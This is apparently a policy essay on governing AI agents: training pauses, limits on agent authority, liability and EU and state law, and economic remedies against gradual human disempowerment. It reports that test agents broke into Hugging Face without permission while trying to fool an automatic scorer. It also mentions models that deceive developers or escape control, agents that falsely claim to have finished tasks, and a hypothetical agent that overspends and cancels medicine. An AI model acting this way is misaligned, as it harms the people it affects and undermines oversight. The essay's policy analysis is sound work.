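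Keeping track of chips has been difficult too. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped supply restricted chips to China. A separate loophole let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department didn't issue a rule to address it until November. MIRI's agreement would need far better tracking, though inspectors would find this easier if China helped enforce the rules.

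Slow diffusion eases the economic pressure on countries to race, as it does in Christiano's scenarios, but it doesn't ease the military pressure. It relieves developers less, because they compete for customers and investors over months. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors. Pacing might therefore be easier for countries to accept than for companies.

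### What a delay would prevent

A training pause is most useful against harm that begins during training. It removes the risk of an agent escaping during the training runs it prevents, and it gives researchers more time to look for influence-seeking before they build the next model. Slow diffusion does neither, so a pause would add protection even where goal-directed AI improves gradually and spreads slowly.

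The effect of a halt depends on which activities it covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in tests, so a ban on new training runs wouldn't have stopped them once their model existed. MIRI's agreement has the same limitation if it doesn't cover testing and internal use. OpenAI's September pause was better suited to this kind of harm because it also covered tests and the use of tools by its most capable models.

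Neither kind of pause prevents existing agents from spreading. During a 20-year halt, companies could continue to adopt these agents, give them access to more accounts and reorganise around them. Shared failures might become more likely, because more institutions might come to depend on the same few old models if developers couldn't train new frontier ones. Engineers would have many years to find and repair the faults in those models, but any fault they missed would affect a larger share of society.

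A halt would do more to prevent gradual disempowerment if existing AI couldn't replace people in most jobs. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment among the risks that a halt would reduce, and it would limit how much work AI could take over. But it wouldn't protect workers whose jobs existing agents could do, and slow adoption would only delay their losses.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Unlike a training pause, this would let development continue while giving hospitals and other institutions more time before criminals obtained those capabilities. It would do nothing about dangerous agents inside the companies, and might leave outsiders knowing less about them.

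## Limits on what agents may control

The two camps have found some agreement on how much authority people should give to the AI agents they already have. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), a group that included three writers of AI 2027, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. The article proposes, among other things, that nobody should let today's AI systems control anything critical on their own. This limit would help whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, but somebody has to turn it into rules for ordinary workplaces.

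### What the two camps agreed on

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. People from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

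They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might beat experts on most existing tests. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still occasionally fail worse than any travel agent would, for example by giving up halfway and then claiming to have bought the ticket. They expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and AI to eventually matter at least as much as the internet.

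They expected AI to work mostly as a tool for now, without operating autonomously for long periods. That forecast has held up poorly, because eight months later OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face. The policy proposals don't depend on the forecast, however.

The proposals start from the judgement that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often miss misaligned behaviour. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. For current systems, this rules out autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The authors also agreed on four other points:

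- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments need enough expertise to evaluate AI and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't provide.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from it and learn about its weaknesses.
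- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it and companies should publish what they know about capabilities and incidents.

### Where the agreement ends

The agreement covers the period before what the essay calls strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps think the world would stop being normal if such AI arrived and came into use within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their view to have failed. They doubt this will happen because they think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory and would need slow feedback from the real world.

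The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that self-improving AI would arrive within 2 to 10 years. The camps still disagree about whether controls outside the model would work on strong AGI.

In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors say they think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI if it takes a long time to get from matching the best people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs. In the mixed case, the agreement could therefore end partway through a slow transition, and the essay doesn't explain how anyone would know.

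There is also a tension within the list, which welcomes diffusion even though diffusion is how people lose influence in the argument for gradual disempowerment. The authors say they don't want people "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible", and people can adopt AI while staying in charge of the decisions that matter. But their examples of critical systems are extreme. A ban on AI control of critical systems would still let an agent choose a hospital's glove supplier, because that choice isn't critical. If agents chose suppliers for every hospital, though, they would together decide which manufacturers stayed in business. Limits on authority therefore have to cover routine tasks as well as nuclear weapons.

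### A purchasing agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to keep its storerooms stocked. The agent may place orders of up to $5,000, and a purchasing manager must approve anything larger. One Saturday, it misreads a notice about a shortage of saline and places the same $3,000 order 40 times. Each order is within the $5,000 limit, but together they cost $120,000. To stay within its monthly budget, the agent then cancels a standing order for an anaesthetic.

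Lawyers expect cases like the hypothetical one in Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), in which an agent that is supposed to buy 10 chairs at $100 each instead buys one chair 1,000 times.

Better training might have prevented the mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on systems outside the agent that can be used whether or not its training worked. It compares training to driving lessons, and these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. Several of its proposals would help the hospital.

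The first is to link the agent to a person or organisation that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The supplier needn't see a name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. Keeping names private matters because a register of everything people do through agents could expose them to harassment or discourage whistleblowers.

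Each running copy of the agent would also have its own identifier. If the purchasing agent had handed the saline problem to several smaller agents, the identifier would link their orders back to the purchasing agent. With the identifier and a record of what the agent did and who approved it, the hospital could see on Monday that one agent had placed all 40 orders and that no manager had looked at any of them. Insurers could also use such records to see which agents people have to correct most often.

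If a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies, a certificate could list the agent's limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per order. The hospital could revoke the certificate if something goes wrong. Suppliers could also give agents a separate way to access their ordering systems, and close it in an emergency while human customers continue to buy. But revocation works only if suppliers check the certificate, and a supplier that lets agents order through its normal website may never notice that the hospital has revoked it.

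Certificates are also only as reliable as their issuers. The company TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because the seal was most useful to websites that had something to hide.

Finally, the hospital would want to undo the damage. If suppliers cancelled the 30 saline orders they hadn't yet shipped, the hospital would save $90,000. It could also reinstate the anaesthetic order, but it couldn't undo any harm to patients whose operations it had postponed. Suppliers may resist allowing cancellations, because they can't plan their stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments could require them to accept some cancellations, as American law already lets people dispute fraudulent card payments. But if mistakes are free to undo,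 the hospital has less reason to supervise its agent. An insurer could deal with this by making the hospital pay the first part of any loss.

Chan and colleagues point out that some of these measures help immediately, while others need many participants. The hospital benefits from human review and reversible orders even if nobody else uses them. An identifier is useless until suppliers recognise it, which could take years when AI spreads slowly.

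### Agents that obey the law

The saline order was a mistake, but an agent could also break the law to help its owner. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a cheap batch of a medicine that it isn't licensed to sell. An agent whose only goals are low costs and adequate supply might buy it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to whoever it works for and obeys the law only when doing so serves them. A henchman may break fewer laws than one would expect, since getting caught would hurt its owner, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it will commit a crime that benefits its owner when nobody is likely to notice. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to commit such crimes.

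Older proposals for law-abiding AI required programmers to translate a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so *Law-Following AI* suggests giving agents a general disposition to obey the law. The law would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They wouldn't have to obey every minor rule, and they could take some legal risks, as people do. Criminal and constitutional law would matter most.

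The case for limits is strongest in government. A police department or tax office whose agents follow any order would be easier to abuse than one whose employees sometimes refuse. Lawsuits are a weak remedy there because officials and the state often have legal immunity. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore calls for verifying that an agent obeys the law before it receives any government power.

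The legal side seems manageable. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an existing example in Spain of a legal actor that has duties without full personhood. The technical side is harder because law-following is a form of alignment, which nobody has solved. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they probably had no permission, so better legal knowledge wouldn't have stopped them.

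A law-following agent would help the hospital only partly. It would turn down the unlicensed medicine, but it would still have ordered the saline 40 times, because buying too much saline is legal.

### Who pays for the mistake

Somebody has to bear the cost of the saline and the postponed operations. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, as Baker Botts explains. A Californian hospital sued by an injured patient therefore couldn't use the defense that the agent had acted alone. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, though, it could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the developer shared the blame. The law doesn't specify how to divide the costs.

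Developers would like their customers to pay for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers' terms make business customers "solely responsible" for them. Hill's *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026) reports a warning from a senior enforcement lawyer in New York that such terms might not fully protect the makers of agents that mishandle customers' money. The hospital's patients also never agreed to such terms.

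In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The case concerned published words, so little can be inferred from it about an agent's purchases. But a developer might offer the same defence for an agent by arguing that the hospital could have checked every order.

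In the United States, the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, even though experts say that current law may not cover agents that act against instructions (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the legal gaps are largest for the companies that develop the models. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would expose developers and business users to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack something. The act could apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not to the saline case.

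A calculation with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Suppose the hospital spends $60,000 a year to have a manager review the agent's orders, which cuts the annual chance of a serious failure from 6% to 1%. A failure costs the hospital $1 million and its patients another $1 million.

| Who pays for a failure | Annual loss that review saves the hospital | Is review worth $60,000 to the hospital? |
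|---|---|---|
| The hospital pays only its own losses | $50,000 | No |
| The hospital also compensates patients | $100,000 | Yes |
| The hospital and the developer split all losses equally | $50,000 | No |

The last row shows that making developers pay can weaken the hospital's reasons to be careful. But the developer can fix a fault once for every hospital that uses its model, and it has little financial reason to do so if customers bear all the losses. A court could divide liability better by considering who could have prevented the particular failure. The developer might pay if the agent misreads simple notices, and the hospital might pay if it lets the agent work all weekend without supervision.

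Liability works best for harms that are moderately expensive and easy to trace. It works badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the responsible company could pay.

### What European and state law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, but calls its thinking about them "only preliminary".

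Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, this rule applies if the purchasing agent emails a salesperson, but not if it deals only with a supplier's software.

The Act's stricter duties, including human oversight, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. European legislators have delayed these duties until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list doesn't include buying hospital supplies, but it would cover an agent that sifts job applications. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) suggests that if the hospital built such an agent, it could have a provider's duties as well as a user's.

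The Act therefore sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and much less by how much authority they have. An assistant that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a person checks every suggestion, while an agent that spends the hospital's money all weekend without supervision probably isn't. The Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains. This sensibly prevents companies from avoiding the rules by adding a person who approves everything, but it also means that giving an agent more freedom doesn't, by itself, bring stricter duties. Autonomy matters more when the Commission decides whether the underlying model poses a systemic risk, a finding that gives the model's developer extra obligations.

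Illinois regulates only developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in January 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says qualified auditors will probably be scarce, because few people both understand AI safety and have auditing experience.

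The law does address agents in extreme cases. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that escape their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and it uses the same levels of harm as Anthropic's draft bill. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Hugging Face attack began with this kind of internal use.

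But it isn't clear that developers would have to report a similar attack. Most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so it's debatable whether their attack would qualify. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer large enough to need an audit. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

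| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Effect on the hospital's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | January 2026 | Neither hospital nor developer can blame the agent's autonomy |
| EU duty to identify AI | Providers of AI that deals with people | August 2026 | Salespeople must know that they are dealing with AI |
| EU high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
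| Illinois's safety law | Frontier developers | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None directly, though auditors may examine the model's developer |

None of these rules limits the agent's spending or requires an identifier, an activity record or a way to cancel its orders. The hospital would have to set up these safeguards through its own policies and contracts.

### Rules before dependence

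Slow diffusion gives hospitals and regulators a good opportunity to limit what agents control. Most businesses in 2026 had no agents. A hospital that is only now getting one can still switch it off, because its staff know how to order saline by phone. It can also refuse to buy an agent that doesn't keep proper records. A few large hospital groups could make suppliers accept identifiers as a condition of doing business, before there are thousands of incompatible systems.

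But slow diffusion doesn't preserve the part of this opportunity that depends on agents' limited abilities. Chan and colleagues expected agents to use separate entrances at first without being required to, because agents struggled with websites designed for people. As agents get better at using these websites, they have less need for a separate entrance.

Competition will also tempt firms to drop human approval. Dickinson Wright notes that running for hours without anyone watching is "the whole selling point" of an agent, and human approval takes away some of that advantage. A hospital might resist, since its patients can't easily go elsewhere, but an online shop whose rivals reorder stock within seconds would find it harder. Rules that apply to every firm in an industry would reduce this pressure, because nobody would lose customers by following them.

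Firms can also keep human approval in name only. Suppose the hospital's agent places 400 orders a day and the manager has one hour to review them. Reviewing every order would leave nine seconds for each, while reviewing only the largest 20 would leave three minutes for each, enough to notice something odd. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore alerts that come too often and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. In the earlier calculation, if hurried review reduced the annual chance of failure only from 6% to 4%, it would save $40,000 in expected losses even with full liability. The hospital would then have good financial reasons to abolish the review.

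Some limits work even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent couldn't spend more than $10,000 a day without approval, it would have placed three of the 40 saline orders and stopped at $9,000. The hospital could also forbid it to cancel medicine orders, since a wrong cancellation can do harm that money can't undo. People would then review only the few decisions that are worth their time. A regulator could check whether the review is genuine by looking at how many orders each manager approves per hour and how often they refuse one.

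These limits make each agent safer, but they don't settle how many decisions people should hand over in total. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. Even if every hospital in a country had a well-supervised, law-abiding purchasing agent, the country could end up with hardly anyone who knows how to buy medical supplies.

The joint essay also proposes its ban for current systems, and its contributors from AI 2027 think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has been rigorously proved safe. There is no agreement on what would count as proof. Ten years of sensible orders would show that the hospital's agent is reliable in ordinary conditions. They would be weaker evidence of how it would behave with much more authority, because an influence-seeking agent would also have reason to build the same record.

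## Keeping people's economic and political influence

Limits on individual agents, training halts and emergency plans would do little to keep people's work, money and votes important over decades. Doing that would require measures to protect human influence directly.

### Four kinds of remedy and no plan

Kulveit and colleagues end *Gradual Disempowerment* with four kinds of remedy. One is to measure the problem. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also study who makes popular culture, how complicated laws are becoming and how AI takes part in lobbying.

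A second kind of remedy limits AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets or trading in markets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because each one means giving up something valuable, so firms gain by evading them. If only some countries accept limits, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

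People could also gain influence through faster, more representative elections and AI "delegates" that argue for the interests of individual citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

The last remedy in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research on how to align whole institutions that contain both people and AI, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment". The paper says that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", though it holds that people can still intervene. Economists and legislators have since worked out some of the remedies in more detail.

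### Building AI that needs people

The most direct way to protect people's economic influence is to keep their work valuable. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (also published by the Hamilton Project (2026) at the Brookings Institution), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider only technology that creates new tasks to be clearly good for workers. Fibre-optic networks, for example, gave electricians new skills to learn and new jobs to do. A robot that installs cables makes an electrician's expertise less valuable. A better cable stripper helps the electrician work faster, but pay may fall if the work becomes cheaper. The economists cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

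They think the market produces too little of this technology, partly because managers can gain from making workers replaceable. Suppose a factory's workers produce goods worth $20 million a year. The workers could earn $7 million elsewhere, but they are so hard to replace that they get $12 million, leaving the owners $8 million. An automated factory would produce only $18 million and cost $9 million to run. The owners would still automate because they would make $1 million more, but the workers would lose $5 million, so society as a whole would be worse off.

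American taxes add to this bias because they fall more heavily on hiring than on automation. If a worker costs $100,000 before tax and equivalent software costs $110,000, a 25% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the software raise those costs to $125,000 and $115,500. The firm then has a reason to choose the software, even though the worker would be cheaper if both were taxed at the same rate.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy, including equal taxes, competition enforcement and grants for research on how people and AI work together. Governments have the most influence in health care and education, where they pay many of the bills. Public insurance covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion Americans spent on health care in 2023, so it could pay for tools that help nurses do more. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of American hospitals with electronic records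 rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This is some evidence that governments can speed up adoption, but it doesn't show that they can pick technologies that raise wages.

In an October 2026 essay, Unger (a Stanford economist) and Narayanan call for engineers to build agents that show their sources, assumptions and methods, respond quickly enough for a real conversation, and let people redirect them while they work. Today, people usually give an agent a task, leave it alone and check the result later. Programming already comes closer to what they want because public code collections record how programmers build software step by step. Without those records, coding agents might have learned to produce finished programs that nobody could read or edit. Law and medicine have no comparable public records. Some companies are now recording how professionals work, but often in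 order to replace those professionals.

Unger and Narayanan call their research directions tentative. There is only a little evidence on tools that help workers. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that let workers with impaired hearing communicate with customers by phone. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, it closed the gap between these workers' customer reviews and those of other workers. A tool for electrical engineers reportedly halved the time it took them to write maintenance reports, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. Design alone may not be enough. The economists suspect that an app that guides cleaners through their work differs little, technically, from one Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss drivers.

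The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, argues that the goal of pro-worker AI is confused. Expertise earns more when it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can reduce the pay of those who already had it. Universal education did the same to the few who could already read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. Gans also finds no clear link between most of the nine policies and a particular market failure. This criticism is fair for general aims such as building expertise in government, but equal taxation does address a specific bias.

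In *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, EIG doubts that officials can predict which technologies will help workers. Its example is the mechanical switches that replaced many American telephone operators. Many of the women who lost these jobs were still out of work years later or had moved to lower-paid jobs, but younger women found work elsewhere without a lasting loss. EIG therefore prefers helping displaced workers to steering the technology. Its case is stronger if AI spreads slowly, because new workers have time to choose other careers, but weaker if AI can eventually do those jobs too.

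Steering means giving up some of the cheaper goods that automation would provide. Companies that sell automation would resist it, and so might some professionals. Acemoglu and colleagues want nurses with AI tools to do more of what doctors do, but the American Medical Association has opposed similar changes for decades. A country could act alone in schools and hospitals, since people mostly use them locally, but its exporters would have to compete with foreign firms that automate more.

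Steering could keep human work valuable for longer, though it does little about agents that already buy, negotiate or lobby without human help. *Steering Technological Progress*, a theoretical paper, finds that steering becomes more desirable as technology begins to reduce the value of labour, but only up to a threshold. Steering is also more useful where the social safety net works poorly.

### Taxes when wages shrink

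If steering fails, governments will need another source of revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the problem into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of that output.

American taxes raise about 25% of GDP. If the government had to raise all of that from wages, the required tax rate would be 25% divided by labour's share of income. Suppose that share fell by one percentage point a year, as in the earlier example. The required rate would rise, but people work less when taxes take more of their pay, which limits how much a wage tax can raise. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the limit is s / (1 + εs) of total output, where s is labour's share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to taxes. The table uses ε = 0.5, meaning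 people work about 5% less if taxes reduce their take-home pay by 10%.

| Year | Labour's share | Wage tax needed to raise 25% of output | Most that a wage tax could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 42% | 46% of output |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 63% | 33% |
| 30 | 30% | 83% | 26% |
| 40 | 20% | Impossible | 18% |

Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption. A 37.5% tax on everything Americans buy would raise about 25% of GDP, whether the buyers' money came from wages or dividends. The government could make the tax progressive by paying everyone the same amount. If each person received $10,000, someone who spent $20,000 before tax would pay $7,500 in tax and come out $2,500 ahead, while someone who spent $200,000 would pay $65,000 more than they received.

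A tax on AI services fits this scheme if only the final customer pays it. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots or computer chips in the first stage, because such taxes would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive. A government could follow this advice and still tax workers and machines equally by cutting taxes on wages and using a consumption tax to replace the lost revenue.

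People with large savings would lose the most, including some pensioners who paid tax when they earned the money and would pay again when they spent it. One country could introduce the tax on its own fairly easily, since many already tax consumption and shoppers are harder to move abroad than data centres. Lobbying would be a bigger problem. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxing different goods at different rates may become more useful as wages matter less. But if companies have agents that can argue for exemptions cheaply, each extra rate gives them another tax break to lobby for. A single rate might be easier to defend, even if it is less efficient in theory.

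A consumption tax also works poorly if agents keep reinvesting money instead of paying it to people. If human consumption fell from two thirds of output to one third, the rate would have to double to 75%. For this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all the capital in the economy. The government then has to decide how much of that capital to take each year for people to consume, leaving the rest to grow.

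Suppose the AI's capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 20% a year before tax. An annual 20% tax on that capital raises $24 trillion in the first year, but the capital then shrinks by 4% a year. A 4% tax raises only $4.8 trillion in the first year, but the capital grows by about 15% a year, and after nine years the lower rate brings in more money annually. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. Under another common assumption about people's preferences, the best tax rate is about 11%.

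These results are theoretical, and the model assumes that a government can tax an AI system that owns everything and that the government wants to spend the money on its citizens. Both assumptions are doubtful if people have already lost their influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It urges legislators to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens, because of the parallel with oil-funded states discussed earlier.

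### Owning part of the machines

People could also share in AI's profits as owners. Korinek and Lockwood list three ways to prepare for this:

- A sovereign wealth fund, in which the government invests in AI companies on the public's behalf.
- Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in those companies.
- Windfall clauses, in which developers promise to share exceptional profits.

A government would have to invest heavily and early for a fund to replace much of the wages people lose. Suppose it invests 1% of GDP every year, the economy grows by 3% a year, and the fund earns 5%. After 30 years, the fund is worth about 40% of GDP and earns about 2% of GDP a year. In the labour-share example, annual wages would have fallen by 30% of GDP by then, so the fund's earnings would replace only about a fifteenth of the loss. If the government invested 5% of GDP a year, they would replace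 about a third. If it invested 1% but started ten years later, the fund would be worth only 24% of GDP by the same date.

AI shares might return more than 5%, which would make the fund more helpful. But a government would have to raise taxes or cut spending now to protect against a loss that might never happen. Voters might resist that more than AI companies would, because a large new buyer tends to raise share prices. The companies would object more strongly if they had to give shares away. A country could set up a fund alone, and this might be particularly useful to countries without major AI developers, since the fund could buy shares in foreign ones.

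Owning shares gives people an income but not necessarily influence. In a national fund, politicians or managers would vote the shares, so people would depend on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Personal shares would give each citizen a separate claim that is harder for a government to withhold. But unless the law prevented it, people who needed money would sell their shares, and those who most needed the protection would lose it.

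Ownership also has to keep giving people influence when AI agents run the companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents do business through a special type of corporation with human owners. It responds to the worry that this would speed up the loss of human influence by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Human owners would be better than none, but this response depends on voting and regulation staying effective.

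### Decisions that only people may make

Another approach is to reserve some decisions for people, whether or not AI could decide better. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says the law takes effect in July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses.

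National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI system that flags someone for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds in the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the AI's conclusion. The reviewer has to do more than sign, so this should work better than the nine-second approvals in the hospital example. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and employers could avoid some of its duties by claiming that the AI's advice was only one factor.

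The governor had vetoed a much broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees. Unions supported the new law, but ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that legislators removed protections for gig workers and a duty to warn employees about AI that would affect their work. The law therefore leaves out gig workers, whom apps manage most closely.

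The cost to employers seems modest. If a company handles 500 disciplinary cases a year and each check takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, the checks cost $60,000 a year. One state can require them on its own because few employers would move to avoid that cost. The law is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents unfair dismissals.

The rule against letting AI fire people will probably have little effect on human influence. It covers decisions about whether an individual deserves to keep a job, but not whether the job should exist. A human manager could still replace 200 warehouse workers with robots and sign every dismissal. An AI agent at another company could cause the same layoffs without breaking the rule, by moving that company's orders to a more automated supplier.

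Protecting people's influence would mean reserving decisions with wider consequences for humans. California has started to do this in medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. A government could similarly require that people, not AI, decide court cases, approve laws and choose who runs large companies. It could also ban AI systems from making political donations on their own account and require companies to disclose when AI agents lobby for them.

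These rules would have bigger drawbacks than the California law. Courts might work more slowly, and companies with human directors might lose business to foreign rivals without them. A country could still reserve its own political decisions for humans, because its parliament doesn't compete with foreign companies. To require human directors, it would probably need agreement with its main trading partners. It would also have to make sure that the people who decide understand their choices, because a legislator who votes on a bill that AI wrote, summarised and recommended makes the decision only in a very narrow sense.

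### What has to come early

Some measures can wait, such as setting the exact tax rate on an AI system that owns a large part of the economy, but others lose much of their value if they start late. A wealth fund needs decades to grow. Steering works best before companies have built their products and working practices around automation. Reserving decisions for people works only while there are people who still know how to make them.

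Political protections may be the most urgent, because strikes become less effective as AI replaces workers. Before that happens, workers could demand limits on AI's role in elections, the police and the army. Those in power would give up relatively little by agreeing while they still relied on human staff.

Voters may prefer other measures, though. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of parties in 33 parliaments, cites research finding that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily spending on skills. Compensation does less to preserve people's influence, because a government can reduce it later. Politicians could offer compensation in a form that people own, such as shares, which would provide both an immediate benefit and longer-term protection.

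Brookings (2026) reported in June that AI's effects on work were barely on the US policy agenda until that year, and that the rush of proposals since then had produced "a soup, not a plan". It suggests combining measures that slow automation, influence employers, strengthen the safety net and make deeper changes. These strategies differ in urgency. A government can raise unemployment benefits within months, but it can't build a large fund that quickly.

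Waiting for clear evidence of job losses would be risky even if AI spreads slowly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Labour's share of income might therefore hold steady for eight years and then drop sharply, instead of falling by a percentage point each year. The drop would come when tax revenue was weak and governments had other problems.

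### Signs that time is running out

No single figure measures human influence, so governments would need several measures. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to identify the points beyond which human influence becomes critically weak. Labour's share of income is an obvious place to start, but it can fall for reasons other than AI. Acemoglu and colleagues note that it has already fallen in the United States and many other countries over the past two decades, mostly before companies had capable AI.

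| Indicator | Where the figures could come from | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | National accounts | It keeps falling during an economic recovery |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | Tax records | It falls below half and governments cut services for workers |
| Jobs lost or left unfilled because of AI | Employers' notices | Numbers rise while the economy is growing |
| Money that AI spends without human approval | Company audits | It grows much faster than spending that people approve |
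| AI's role in lobbying and writing laws | Lobbying registers, parliamentary records | Legislators can't explain bills without AI's help |
| Attempts to overrule AI | Courts, regulators and company boards | People try to reverse decisions but can't |

California will soon collect some of this information. From January 2027, an employer that makes a mass layoff largely because of AI or other automation must state which jobs and tasks it is automating, and the state will publish summaries. National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* adds that employers may also have to report when they stop hiring because technology has reduced the need for staff. Those reports could be more useful than layoff counts, since a company can shrink its workforce for years by not replacing people who leave. But employers will decide which cause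 to report, and some may blame a weak economy instead of automation.

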